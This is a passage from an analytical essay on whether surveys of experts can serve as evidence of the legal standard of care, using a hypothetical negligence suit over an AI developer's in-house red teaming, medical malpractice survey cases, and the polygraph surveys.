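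The same is true of the majority. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, the median respondent spent about 15 seconds on each statement. Respondents who answered that quickly may well have had good reasons for endorsing outside red teams, but their answers don't show them. They also can't revise their answers, as an expert witness can, after learning what this developer's team did during its month of testing.

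### Rules that require more than a handful

Australian courts never gave *Bolam* the force it had in England, and in 1992 the High Court of Australia refused to let it govern warnings to patients. After an insurance crisis a decade later, the states restored a form of *Bolam* by statute. The official review panel behind the change, led by the judge David Ipp, worried that the English rule could protect doctors who followed an opinion held only by a small local group. It cited a hospital in Auckland where doctors had for years withheld the usual treatment from women with early signs of cervical cancer.

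New South Wales protects a professional who acted in a way "widely accepted in Australia by peer professional opinion as competent professional practice". The opinion doesn't have to be universal, and the court may find that more than one opinion is widely accepted. A court can disregard an opinion it considers irrational. Queensland's statute also requires acceptance by "a significant number of respected practitioners in the field". Under both laws, the professional must establish the defence. A group as small as eleven surgeons in a thousand would struggle to meet either test, unless the court treated them as a separate field.

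Many American states have a doctrine of "two schools of thought", which excuses a doctor who followed one recognised approach when the profession was divided. In *Jones v. Chitester* (1992), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered two versions of the doctrine, one based on the quality of a school's supporters and one on their number, and required both. A "considerable number" of respected practitioners must support the treatment, though they needn't be a majority. The court declined to say what number is considerable, but it said the defendant's expert must give factual reasons for believing that a considerable number agree. Survey results would be an obvious way to do that.

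Other states have used the phrase "respectable minority", which suggests a smaller group. In 1967 a federal court in Arizona accepted about 65 doctors nationwide who favoured a type of injection for neck injuries as a respectable minority. The defendant still lost because he had departed from their method. A developer that relies on a minority view would likewise have to show that it properly carried out the kind of in-house testing the minority approves of.

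The Texas Supreme Court rejected both phrases in *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), partly because they might lead jurors to think that a poll of the profession decides what malpractice is. The standard in Texas is what a reasonable and prudent doctor would have done in the circumstances. Peters counted 21 jurisdictions that had moved towards a similar test by 2000, although custom remains influential in most states.

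Disagreement between the witnesses at trial does not by itself prove that a second school of thought exists. American judges have sometimes come close to assuming that it does. In 1953 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case because the experts disagreed about the best treatment, and the judges did not want a jury to resolve a medical question that divided doctors. Canadian judges have been stricter. In the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Cleveland v. Hamilton Health Sciences Corp. (Henderson General Division) et al* (2011), a specialist had ordered a third screening test for a baby whose first two results were high, when a diagnostic test would have caught the disease. He argued that no protocol at the time specified which test to choose. The court accepted that a respectable minority can protect a doctor, but held that conflicting expert evidence isn't enough to establish one.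 Experts almost always disagree, so doctors would otherwise win nearly every case.

This matters for AI because both experts in the chatbot case have strong credentials and no protocol specified whom the developer should invite. Under the Ontario approach, the computer science professor would have to show that competent developers regard in-house testing as enough, not just that he does.

The newest American wording comes from the American Law Institute, whose members approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in 2024. Peters quotes the draft they voted on, which requires the care and skill "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in comparable circumstances. The drafters had considered a standard based on what a reasonable provider would do. Peters thinks they rejected it because jurors might then invent their own medical norms.

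That wording leaves open how many providers must regard the care as competent. "Among" suggests more than a few, but the rule can hardly require unanimity, because doctors who review the same malpractice files typically disagree about 25–30% of the time. Peters expects that more than one school of thought will sometimes be acceptable, and that juries will decide cases in which each side has an expert with credible scientific support. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to a question researchers could put in a survey: "Would you regard this as competent?"

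### Would AI developers get a professional test at all?

Every rule so far was written for doctors or for professionals generally. An AI developer may not get the benefit of any of them.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 is the most recent official guidance on this question, and it tends to disfavour the developer. As A&O Shearman describes it, only a professional can rely on what a reasonable body of the profession would have done, and other defendants face the ordinary reasonable-person standard. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the statement's professionals are people such as doctors, lawyers, auditors and architects, who may be liable for harm if they fail to use reasonable skill and care.

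The taskforce discusses developers mainly under ordinary negligence. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that a negligence claim may fail if a "reasonable programmer" would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the software went wrong. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* describes the same division in the draft, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that most of the analysis did not change after the consultation. None of these accounts mentions a ruling that developers can never be professionals.

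English judges have also applied *Bolam* to work that resembles medicine much less than AI engineering does. In *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council* (2000), a family could not escape a fire through locked windows, and the Court of Appeal used *Bolam* to judge the council's choice of locks. One of the three judges dissented. A developer could argue that designing a test programme for a language model takes at least as much specialist skill as choosing a window lock.

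American courts have mostly refused to recognise computer malpractice. A federal court in New Jersey gave the standard reason in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), that an activity isn't a profession with special duties just because it is technically complex and important to business. The plaintiffs in those cases usually wanted a professional standard because they thought it would be more demanding, whereas in the chatbot case the developer would want one because it protects minority views.

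Scholars disagree about whether AI developers should be allowed to set their own legal standard of care, as doctors traditionally have. One argument for letting doctors do so is that lay jurors lack the expertise to judge their work, and this applies at least as well to machine learning. The other is that the profession can be trusted to set an adequate standard, which is a much weaker argument for a company racing its competitors to release a product.

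Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* proposes making AI engineering a profession that courts can trust to set its own standards. Engineers would need licences and would answer to independent professional bodies with codes of conduct, and courts could then hold them to the profession's standards. None of these institutions exists yet, so the proposal gives a defendant in a current case little to rely on. The user could even cite it to argue that, without these institutions, courts can't yet trust developers to set their own standard.

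Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) questions whether a malpractice standard suits AI. Choi argues that the standard suits work that society can't do without, that can cause severe harm, and on which experts can't agree on uniform rules. He thinks conventional software fits that description. But he argues that AI was not yet essential, and that modern machine learning methods are similar enough that experts may come to agree on how to use them safely. The claim that AI is not essential looks weaker now than it did in 2024.

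Choi would start with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Surveys about reasonable care would then have little bearing on whether the developer is liable. As AI becomes an ordinary part of life, he would move to a malpractice standard where experts still disagree and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

If the 98% result shows that experts agree on outside red teaming, then by Choi's reasoning ordinary negligence applies, and the developer loses the protection that a professional test gives to minority views. To keep that protection, the developer would have to persuade the court that the field is more divided than the survey suggests.

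### Why 98% doesn't rule out a responsible minority

If an English court does apply *Bolam* to the developer, the user has to persuade the judge that no responsible body of opinion accepts a month of in-house red teaming without outsiders, while the developer only has to point to one that does.

Experts' endorsement of outside red teaming is a poor guide to whether they would accept a developer's decision to go without it, because experts often accept choices they wouldn't make themselves. In the Singapore case, for example, the doctors had given their patient a single radiation dose of 20 gray. One of their own experts would have given 13–15, and another, who called the dose aggressive, would have given no more than 16–17. The judges still found enough logical support for the dose among the defence experts, though by "the slimmest of margins". If researchers had asked those two experts whether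 doctors should keep the dose below 18 gray, both would presumably have said yes, and a lawyer could have used their answers as evidence against the doctors they were testifying for.

So we can't tell how many of the 50 people who agreed that companies should commission external red teams would consider a good in-house team competent. The one person who didn't agree may simply have been unsure.

A better question would fix that problem, but a small survey could still miss a view that few experts hold. If researchers asked directly whether in-house testing alone is acceptable, and 1.1% of the field thought so (the same share as in *De Freitas*), each randomly chosen respondent would have a 98.9% chance of not holding that view. The chance that none of 51 respondents held it would be 0.989^51, or about 57%. The survey would therefore be more likely than not to miss everyone in a group that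 an English court might accept as a responsible body.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the researchers would need 271 respondents. If the field had exactly 1,000 members, about 240 would be enough, because each person they question leaves fewer people to question.

| Share of the field that accepts in-house testing | Chance that a random sample of 51 finds no one | Respondents needed for a 95% chance of finding someone |
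|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 57% | 271 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 5% | 7% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |

Random samples the size of the other surveys would be less likely to miss a 1.1% minority. The chance of missing it is 43% with 76 respondents, as in the study by Uuk and colleagues, 16% with the 166 who took part in the thresholds survey, and just under 5% with the 272 experts of Saeri and colleagues. But none of those surveys asked about in-house testing or drew its respondents at random. If most of the people who accept in-house testing work at two companies that the researchers didn't contact, a larger sample from the same list would miss them too.

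A unanimous survey result does not rule out a dissenting minority. If all 51 people in a random sample said that in-house testing was unacceptable, up to 5.7% of the field could disagree under the usual 95% confidence limit. In a field of a thousand, that would be 57 people, about five times as many as supported the surgeon in *De Freitas*.

The developer has a much easier task. A survey can help a defendant under *Bolam* even when a large majority of respondents reject the defendant's practice. If eight of 51 respondents called the developer's testing competent, they would make up 16% of the sample, and no one could say that only a single hired witness held that view. The developer could then call one or two of the eight, if they agreed to be identified, to explain their reasons.

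### The chatbot case under each rule

The table shows how each side could use the 98% result. Every row except the last assumes that the court treats the developer as a professional.

| Rule | The injured user's argument | The developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* and *Maynard* | Almost everyone endorses outside red teams, so a developer that skips them has to justify itself | The survey didn't ask whether in-house testing is acceptable, and a small responsible body is enough |
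| *Bolitho* | The precaution is cheap compared with an overdose, and no logical reason supports leaving it out | Its experts weighed the cost, the risk of leaks and the limits of outside access against a month of skilled internal work |
| New South Wales and Queensland | With 98% in favour of outsiders, testing without them can't be widely accepted | The field can widely accept two practices at once, and endorsing one doesn't condemn the other |
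| Pennsylvania's two schools | One person in 51 is not a considerable number | That person is not a count of those who accept in-house testing, which may be much higher |
| Respectable minority | The professor's opinion doesn't prove that a minority exists | Named practitioners at other companies test in the same way |
| "Regarded as competent" | Peers this united would not call a developer competent if it ignored them | People who recommend a precaution may still regard work without it as competent |
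| Ordinary negligence | The field knew of the precaution and recommended it, so a careful company would have taken it | The survey doesn't show that outsiders would have prevented this harm at a reasonable cost |

The user's argument in the first row has some support in English law. The High Court notes in *Shally* that a practitioner who injures someone by departing from accepted methods will normally have to justify the departure. The argument would be strong if outside red teaming were accepted in the sense that developers actually do it, but the survey shows only that people recommend it.

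The user probably has a better chance under *Bolitho*. He could compare the developer with the doctors in *Hucks*, who knew of a grave danger and an easy remedy. The strength of that comparison depends on how much more an outside red team costs than penicillin, and on whether the developer had a reason for not using outsiders or never considered them. Judges might be more willing to question the experts' opinion about red teaming than about medicine. The Singapore court observed that judges intervene more freely in other professions, but its reason was that they understand legal practice better than medicine, and they don't understand red teaming well either.

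The choice of experts would also matter. Under the *North Cumbria* guidance, a computer science professor who has never tested a commercial chatbot has less relevant experience than a former safety researcher who did so professionally. The developer would therefore benefit from a second expert who has run a red team. The user's expert could also lose credibility by refusing to concede that in-house teams ever do competent work.

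The English taskforce and most American courts would probably judge the developer under ordinary negligence, where the minority rules don't apply. The judge or jury can weigh the risk against the cost of the precaution and find the developer careless even if some competent people would have done the same. The 98% figure helps the user more under ordinary negligence than under any of the professional tests, because he doesn't have to show that no responsible person disagrees.

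Under every rule, the user would still have to prove that outside testers would have made a difference. Mandagere reports that the taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps in the evidence by experiment. If the developer has kept the release version of the model, the user's lawyers could ask the court to let an outside team attack it for an afternoon, to see whether anyone thinks of the novelist approach.

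## Have surveys of professionals been used in litigation before?

Surveys of professionals have been used in litigation, mostly in American cases and with mixed results. Lawyers and witnesses in malpractice cases have polled doctors and dentists to find out how a competent colleague would have treated the patient. In arguments over scientific evidence, both supporters and opponents of the lie detector have cited surveys of scientists. One careful survey of doctors may have persuaded a defendant to seek a settlement, but two appeal courts ruled that witnesses should not have told juries about more casual polls.

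### Doctors who don't know what other doctors do

Arthur Hartz, a physician and researcher at the University of Iowa, thought bias was only part of the problem with expert witnesses. He said in Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* that "few physicians know how others practice" and that most assume others practise as they do. Reformers had suggested that judges, instead of the parties, should pick the experts, but Hartz replied that an unbiased witness can also be wrong.

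Hartz and his colleagues, who included the law professor Michael Green, asked other doctors directly. They wrote one-page summaries of malpractice cases in which nobody disputed the patient's symptoms and the question was whether the doctor should have ordered a test or referred the patient to a specialist. Three summaries described closed cases, three were altered versions of those, and one described a case still in progress. The researchers sent the summaries to randomly chosen doctors in Iowa, and Hartz expected 25–35% to reply. Without payment, 219 of 350 community family doctors (63%) and 110 of 216 community specialists (51%) replied.

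In the three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the family doctors said they would have made a different referral decision from the defendant's. The researchers also had the testimony from each side's expert. In every closed case, at least 65% of the doctors disagreed with one of the two experts, so a jury that believed that expert would have been misled about what most local doctors thought.

The percentages are rough because each doctor judged only one of the seven summaries, which left about 30 family doctors per case. The 47% figure therefore has a margin of error of about 18 points, which is too large to tell whether that defendant was in the majority or the minority.

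The altered versions let the researchers check whether doctors judge a colleague more harshly when the patient does badly. They found that the quality of the care affected the doctors' judgments more than the outcome did. In one case the patient died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms, but most of the doctors thought the defendant had acted adequately.

*An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up article on the same work, reports that 64% of the doctors who held unorthodox views about how to practise thought their views were mainstream. If AI specialists are similar, the professor and the former safety researcher in the chatbot case could both sincerely tell the jury that the field agrees with them, even though at least one of them would be wrong.

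The other result is that some doctors accepted care they would not have given themselves. In the four real cases, between 37% and 62% of the respondents considered the care reasonable. Yet in one of those cases only 12% would have made the same referral decision as the defendant, so at least a quarter of the respondents must have considered a decision reasonable that they would not have made. Relias Media reports that 80% of doctors found the care inadequate in a case of late-diagnosed appendicitis, which doesn't quite fit these figures, but it may have been describing the answers about referral.

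AI specialists who endorse external red teams may be just as tolerant of a developer that tested its model in-house.

### A survey that one side paid for

A claimant's lawyer who had read about the method in a trade journal gave Graber and colleagues the medical records from his case and paid for the survey. The patient was a 35-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain. Her doctor had admitted her to hospital with a preliminary diagnosis of gastroenteritis and constipation, but she got steadily worse and died. The autopsy found a perforated ulcer.

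Two physicians summarised the records separately, then settled their differences. Two more checked that the summary was clear and complete enough for respondents to judge the care. The summary stopped a few hours before the patient's death and did not mention the ulcer. Respondents first read what the doctor knew at admission and had to say what they thought was wrong with the patient and which tests they would order. They then read about the hospital stay and rated the doctor's care from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent), with 4 as minimally acceptable.

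The Iowa Medical Society supplied a list of 234 family doctors and internists who practised in smaller communities, as the defendant did. The researchers put the list in random order and took the first 20 names. They wrote to these doctors on the society's letterhead, offered each $50 and telephoned anyone who didn't reply. Eighteen answered, and their payments totalled $900, about what three hours of an expert witness's time would cost at the rates the researchers quote. All 16 academic family doctors in a separate group also answered.

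All 18 community doctors would have ordered a CT scan or a surgical consultation at admission, but the defendant ordered neither. Sixteen of the 18 (89%) rated the care below standard, as did all 16 academics.

The claimant's lawyer sent the results to the defence, whose lawyers said at the first hearing that they wanted to mediate. Mediation so early in a malpractice claim is extremely rare, and the claimant's lawyer believed that the survey had influenced the decision. However, he had commissioned the survey, so he was not a neutral judge of its effect. The case was also probably strong without it, since all 18 doctors would have called for a scan or a surgeon.

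#### The two who disagreed

Two of the 18 doctors (11%) rated the care acceptable, but with such a small sample the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 35%. Where the law protects a responsible minority, the defence would naturally have stressed the upper figure.

The doctors' explanations weaken that argument. One of the two was the only respondent who hadn't considered that the patient might have an acute abdomen, a sudden and dangerous condition that often needs surgery. The other rated the care excellent, and would have recommended a psychiatrist for pain management and a drug for irritable bowel. Graber and colleagues remark that these two might have committed malpractice if they had treated her.

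An English judge applying *Bolitho* could have examined whether the doctors' opinions had a logical basis, because the researchers asked them for a diagnosis and their reasons as well as a score.

The researchers asked two kinds of question, and each suits a different legal rule. Answers about which tests a doctor would order are evidence of customary care. Ratings are evidence of whether the care was reasonable, which matters more in states that have moved away from custom and under the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom informs the restatement's standard but does not determine it.

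#### What the researchers conceded

Graber and colleagues suggested four uses for surveys. A claimant's lawyer could test the strength of a case before spending heavily on it, either side could strengthen its position in mediation, and at trial a survey could support one's own expert or challenge the other side's. They did not think surveys could replace expert witnesses.

They also listed cases the method doesn't suit. A survey can't show whether a surgeon's hand slipped. It works badly when the parties dispute the facts, for instance when a doctor claims to have recommended a follow-up test and the patient denies it. And a result of 89% may not decide the case where the law excuses a doctor who followed a second school of thought.

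Claimants' lawyers consistently feared that doctors would protect a colleague, though the Iowa doctors mostly did not. Any lawyer who commissions a survey also risks an unwelcome answer, and 18 independent doctors are harder to replace before trial than one hired expert.

The high response rate may not carry over to other surveys either. The researchers thought it was partly due to doctors' anger about malpractice suits, the medical society's support, and possibly a cooperative attitude among people in the Midwest.

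### Two courts that objected

*Ascertaining Customary Care in Malpractice Cases* (Cramm, Hartz and Green, 2002) argues that a sound survey of the relevant doctors would be better evidence of customary care than the testimony courts often get, and that a medical expert could reasonably rely on one. Expert witnesses are supposed to describe customary care, but according to the paper they often give their own view of what is appropriate or describe how they would have treated the patient.

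The Iowa Court of Appeals considered that argument in *Edward Franzen v. Alan W. Kruger and West Union Dental Associates* (2019), though the survey before it was a weak example of such evidence. A farmer had gone to a general dentist to have a cracked molar removed. A drill bit ended up in his lung, and surgeons removed part of the lung. He argued, among other things, that the dentist should have propped his mouth open with a bite block and put gauze across his throat.

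The farmer's expert, a general dentist from Beverly Hills, had sent a questionnaire to the directors of oral surgery programmes around the country. It listed four steps for extracting a molar, including using a mouth prop and a throat pack, and asked the directors whether they agreed that this was the protocol they taught. About 36 replied, and they generally agreed. The trial judge let her tell the jury about the responses, and the jury awarded the farmer $400,000.

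The appeal judges ordered a new trial. Iowa allows experts to base their opinions on otherwise inadmissible evidence, such as statements made outside court, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. But the dentist had never testified that her colleagues rely on such surveys, and the farmer had offered no evidence that her methods were sound. Two dentists called by the defence had disagreed with her about the standard of care, so the judges thought the survey had probably influenced the verdict.

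The survey had other faults. The respondents train oral surgeons, but the defendant was a general dentist. They described what they teach, which may be more careful than what competent dentists ordinarily do. The response rate is also uncertain, because the farmer's lawyer spoke of 50 or 60 universities and the expert of about a hundred questionnaires. It was between 36% and 72%, depending on whose figure is right.

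Schuett and colleagues documented their 2023 survey far better than this. But their questions had a similar form, and only some of their respondents worked at the companies whose conduct a court would be judging.

The judges added that their decision was "not an indictment of all survey evidence". They cited Cramm and colleagues' view that properly conducted surveys would improve malpractice litigation, and noted eight factors that those writers had found federal judges using to assess a survey's methods.

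#### The curbside consultation

The Florida Supreme Court was less encouraging in *Beth Linn, Et Al. v. Basil D. Fossum, M.D., Et Al* (2006). A urologist had failed to diagnose a cut in the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. The defence expert, also a urologist, said before trial that she would have inserted stents to drain the urine. But she thought the defendant's decision to watch and wait met the standard of care.

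She had reached that view after describing the case to five urologists in private practice and five on a university's staff. She said all ten agreed that the defendant had met the standard. At trial she told the jury that she had presented the case to these colleagues, and then gave her opinion. The jury found for the defendant.

The court held that an expert, when questioned by the side that called her, may not testify that she relied on consultations with colleagues. The other side can't cross-examine the colleagues, and the judge can't tell whether they were qualified or had heard all the relevant facts. Justice Pariente, who wrote the opinion, called testimony by consensus "essentially immune to challenge". She also asked whether experts would start soliciting opinions over the internet, and whether trials would become "a battle over how many other experts were consulted".

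Two of the seven justices dissented. *Florida Supreme Court* (Sorrel, 2006), a report in a medical newspaper, says one of them argued that malpractice cases need a special rule because the expert has to know what others in the profession do. The defendant's lawyer called the result a paradox for the same reason. The claimant's lawyer answered that experts should get this knowledge from their own education, training and experience. Hartz had found knowledge of this kind to be unreliable.

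A proper survey would meet some of the court's objections. Researchers can choose respondents by a published rule, give them all the same written facts and keep their answers for the other side to inspect. But nobody could cross-examine the respondents, and the court also said that Florida law does not let experts conduct "a survey of a myriad of other experts or colleagues".

In the chatbot case, the former safety researcher might have called ten friends at other companies before testifying that the field considers outside red teaming essential. In a Florida court, he could not have told the jury about those calls when the user's lawyer questioned him. He could still have given the same opinion based on his own experience, and the jury would have known even less about its basis.

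Coscia (2020) writes in *Trust Me I'm a Doctor* that lawyers in malpractice suits seldom ask judges to exclude an expert for lack of reliable data, although they do so in other kinds of case. Most state courts accept testimony about doctors' custom in place of such data. An expert who simply asserts what the profession does may therefore face less resistance than one who measures it badly.

### Surveys and the acceptance of a method

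Surveys have been used for longer in arguments about general acceptance, meaning agreement in the relevant scientific community that a method is sound. In these arguments, the judge is deciding whether the jury should hear evidence produced by the method, not whether the defendant was careful.

It could come up in the chatbot case if the user's lawyers hired an outside team to attack the release version of the model, and the team found the novel-writing trick. The developer might object that people who know a fault exists will find it sooner than people who don't, so the experiment can't show what outside testers would have found before release. The judge would then have to decide whether the method is good enough for the jury to hear the result.

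American judges have two main tests for admitting scientific evidence. The older one comes from a murder trial in Washington. James Frye's lawyer wanted to call William Marston, who claimed he could detect lies from changes in blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and the appeal court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923). According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of the Polygraph*, the court required a scientific principle to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and this became the dominant rule for the next seventy years.

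In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* rule in the federal courts. Federal judges now decide whether expert evidence is relevant and reliable, considering factors such as the method's error rate. General acceptance is still one of those factors. Some states kept *Frye*, and some judges in those states have since borrowed from *Daubert*.

A survey of scientists can largely answer the question under *Frye*, because that question is about what scientists think. It counts for less under *Daubert*, since a judge may find that a popular method produces too many errors.

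### The lie detector surveys

The modern polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the *control question test*, the version most common in criminal cases, the examiner asks about the crime ("Did you stab John?") and also about the past in vaguer terms ("Have you ever hurt someone to get revenge?"). In theory, an innocent person worries more about the vague questions and a guilty person more about those on the crime.

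Critics doubt both halves of the theory. An innocent suspect can easily see which question matters most, and a guilty one can bite his tongue or curl his toes to produce a strong reaction to the vague questions. In one set of experiments, at least half of the guilty participants beat the test after less than 30 minutes of instruction.

Researchers surveyed the Society for Psychophysiological Research, whose members study how mental states affect the body, at least three times. Supporters of the polygraph relied on the first two surveys. The psychologists William Iacono and David Lykken reported a third in *The validity of the Lie detector* (1997), along with a survey of Fellows of the American Psychological Association's general psychology division. *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) sets out the questions and results.

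| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two earlier surveys | Members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research | Whether polygraph interpretation is a useful diagnostic tool alongside other information | About 61% agreed in both |
| Iacono and Lykken | 91% of the society's members surveyed and 74% of the Fellows surveyed | Whether the control question test is scientifically sound | About a third agreed |
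| Iacono and Lykken | The same two groups | Whether courts should admit polygraph evidence | About a quarter agreed |
| Iacono and Lykken | The same two groups | Whether the test is standardised | 20% agreed |
| Iacono and Lykken | The same two groups | Whether the test is objective | 10% agreed |

Members of one society thus seemed to approve of the polygraph in two surveys and to reject it in a third. The questions probably explain most of the difference. To count as approving in the earlier surveys, respondents only had to say that the polygraph was useful when combined with other information. The question did not specify a type of test, and neither survey covered accuracy or use in court.

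A person can call the polygraph both useful and unsound without contradiction. Even Iacono, a firm opponent of the test, concedes that it may help investigators and may lead suspects to confess, so he might almost have agreed with the earlier statement.

Iacono and Lykken tried to make their questions more exact by naming the control question test and describing it in the words of one of its leading proponents, so that nobody could accuse them of misrepresenting it. They also compared respondents who said they knew a lot about the test's validity with those who knew less, and found little difference in their opinions.

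Supporters of the polygraph objected to this survey too. They argued that the covering letter presented the subject as a question about whether courts should admit the test, and so invited scientists to make a legal or political judgment. The objection has some force against the question on admissibility, but it's harder to see why a letter about courts would lead two thirds of respondents not to agree that the test is scientifically sound.

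The AI surveys on staged release differ in much the same way, since more specialists said companies should use it than said it would work. A lawyer who quoted only one of those surveys would be using the evidence as selectively as both sides did with the polygraph.

### What judges made of the disagreement

Judges have mostly excluded polygraph results. Shniderman (2012), in *You Can’t Handle the Truth*, counted 29 states that barred them entirely and 15 that admitted them only if both sides had agreed before the test. Only New Mexico admitted them routinely.

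The federal judge in *United States v. Cordoba* (1998) found that the polygraph had become a useful technique for many diagnostic or investigative purposes, but that scientists did not generally accept it where reliability is critical, as it is in a courtroom. This finding comes close to reconciling the surveys, since both the 61% and the one third are consistent with it.

He relied heavily on the experts who testified before him, writing that their conflicting evidence demonstrated a lack of general acceptance. Under this approach, the side that wants to keep a method out can help its case by finding a credible scientist who dislikes it. A survey could be a good answer to that scientist's testimony if it showed that nearly all other scientists approved of the method, but the polygraph surveys did not show this.

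The Supreme Court considered the polygraph in the same year, in *United States v. Scheffer*. Edward Scheffer was an airman who worked as an informant on Air Force drug investigations. A urine test showed methamphetamine. He said he had not knowingly taken it, and wanted to offer as evidence a polygraph test in which the examiner had found no sign of deception. A military rule banned all polygraph evidence, and he argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

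The Court upheld the ban. Justice Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable" and that the scientific community remained "extremely polarized". He supported those statements with legal textbooks and studies of accuracy (opinion reprinted in American Polygraph Association, 1998). One book put the test's accuracy in laboratory studies at about 87%, while Iacono and Lykken, in a chapter separate from their survey, thought field studies suggested accuracy little better than a coin toss. Thomas did not cite the surveys of scientists' opinions in that passage.

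He didn't need a majority of scientists on either side, because the question was whether the military had acted arbitrarily, and serious disagreement among scientists was enough to show that it hadn't. Shniderman complains that later courts have used remarks from the opinion to exclude lie-detection evidence in cases that raised different questions.

#### Who belongs to the field

Measuring acceptance requires first deciding whose acceptance matters. The *Frye* court looked to physiologists and psychologists. In the 1970s, two federal courts added psychiatrists, neurophysiologists and polygraph examiners.

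Other judges have distrusted the examiners. The Michigan Supreme Court excluded polygraph evidence in 1977 partly because the defendant had called no disinterested experts. In 2005 a Florida appeal court rejected a finding of general acceptance because the trial judge had heard only from "two people who earn a living by giving polygraph tests". Judges also pointed to poor training. State and local examiners typically took a course of about seven weeks.

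Judges have been more receptive to fingerprint examiners than to polygraph examiners. Shniderman cites the scholar Simon Cole, who found that judges accept fingerprint evidence because fingerprint examiners accept it, and that they deliberately exclude research scientists from the relevant community. Judges might have accepted polygraph evidence too if they had treated polygraph examiners the same way.

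A court could reasonably discount an AI testing firm's opinion that outside testing works, since the firm sells that testing. But the fingerprint cases suggest that a judge might also treat the testers as the only people who understand the work.

### When a description becomes evidence

Iacono and Lykken carried out their surveys with the courts in mind, but lawyers have also used surveys that weren't designed for litigation. As psychologists became more involved in child custody cases, researchers surveyed them to find out which tests and interviews they used to evaluate parents. According to Martindale (2007), in *Survey Data*, an "unintended consequence" was that people began to cite the results to prove that a method was generally accepted, especially in states that followed *Frye*.

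Widespread use is weak evidence that a method is sound. An evaluator may give a personality test because she learned it as a student, because the local judge expects it, or because every other evaluator in the area uses it. Each new user makes the next survey more favourable to the test, even if nobody has checked whether its results are related to how well a person looks after a child.

The same could happen with AI safety practices. If researchers reported that most developers run the same set of automated attacks before release, a defendant might offer the finding as proof that the attacks test safety well. The finding would be useful evidence of custom, but the developers may have picked those attacks because they are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare with a competitor's.

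A lawsuit would be a new use for the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues too. Their respondents had no reason to think about how a lawyer might later read "should". Some might have answered more cautiously if they had known their agreement could help show that a particular company had been negligent.

### Membership lists and concrete cases

The Iowa researchers could sample doctors at random because the medical society had a list of them. Iacono and Lykken could say what share of a scientific society had replied because the society knew who its members were. A list may not include the right people, but the other side can check who is on it.

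No such list exists for people who are competent to test AI models. Among the published AI surveys, the one on thresholds came closest, since most of its invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts. But membership in that network is not evidence that a person has ever tested a model. If a researcher drew 20 names from it at random, as Graber and colleagues did from their list of 234, the sample might not consist of the developer's peers.

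The Iowa method of asking about a concrete case would be easier to copy. A researcher could describe the chatbot developer's month of red teaming: how many people took part, what kinds of attack they tried, what they found and what the company fixed. The description would stop at the release date and leave out the man in hospital. Respondents would first say what further testing they would have done, if any, and then rate the developer's testing from terrible to excellent.

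Suppose that 45 of 50 respondents would have hired outsiders, but 30 of the 50 rated the in-house work at least minimally acceptable. The user could cite the first figure to show that informed people thought the precaution worth taking, and the developer could cite the second under any test based on what competent practitioners accept. The published surveys can't supply the second figure, because none of them included an account of one company's testing for respondents to judge.

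Writing the description would be harder than it was in Iowa, where nurses and doctors had recorded the woman's temperature, blood pressure and treatment at the time and her lawyer could hand over the chart. A developer's records of its red teaming may be incomplete, and they would normally stay confidential until a court ordered their disclosure. If the two sides then disagreed about what the testers had tried, the survey would face the problem of disputed facts that Graber and colleagues warned about. One solution would be to write two versions of the description and send each to a different group, much as Hartz and his colleagues did with their altered cases.

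It would also be harder to keep respondents from knowing whose case they were judging. To an Iowa doctor, an unnamed internist could have been any of hundreds of colleagues. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI specialist might recognise the company from a few details of its test programme, and might work for it or for a competitor.

A survey made for a particular case would also lack the existing AI surveys' independence from litigation. The eight factors that Cramm and colleagues identified include whether the lawyers stayed out of the survey and whether the people conducting it knew it was for litigation. The Iowa malpractice survey does badly on both, since the claimant's lawyer paid for it and supplied the records. The AI surveys do well because the researchers were trying to inform policy and had no lawsuit in mind.

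## Who answered, and does it matter where they work?

Suppose the injured user's expert tells the jury that 98% of specialists favour external red teams. The developer's lawyer can't cross-examine the 51 people behind that figure, but she can ask the expert how the researchers found them, why 41 others never answered, and which companies the respondents worked for. Some of the answers are in the published papers, though not all of them help her client.

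### How the researchers chose their experts

Schuett and colleagues hand-picked the 92 people on their 2023 list, considering their expertise and whether they were likely to be available and willing to take part. They concede that the list was "likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team" and probably missed some leading people.

Their charts nevertheless show a 95% confidence interval around each average. Such an interval reflects how much the result would vary by chance if researchers repeatedly picked 51 names at random from a long list. For staged release, which 47 of the 51 respondents endorsed, the textbook formula gives a margin of about plus or minus seven percentage points.

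The team did not draw the 92 names at random, and it would have invited nearly the same people if it had started again the next day. A team with different contacts and a different idea of expertise might have got the same result or one twenty points lower, and there is no formula for predicting which.

A margin of error for "the field" also requires some idea of who belongs to it. The three research teams listed 92, 303 and 379 people. Uuk and colleagues call their 303 the "target population", but they compiled the list from papers they considered influential, recommendations from peers and their own professional networks. For the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues added 111 researchers from outside the OECD's network, whose citation counts ranged from 110 to 164,469.

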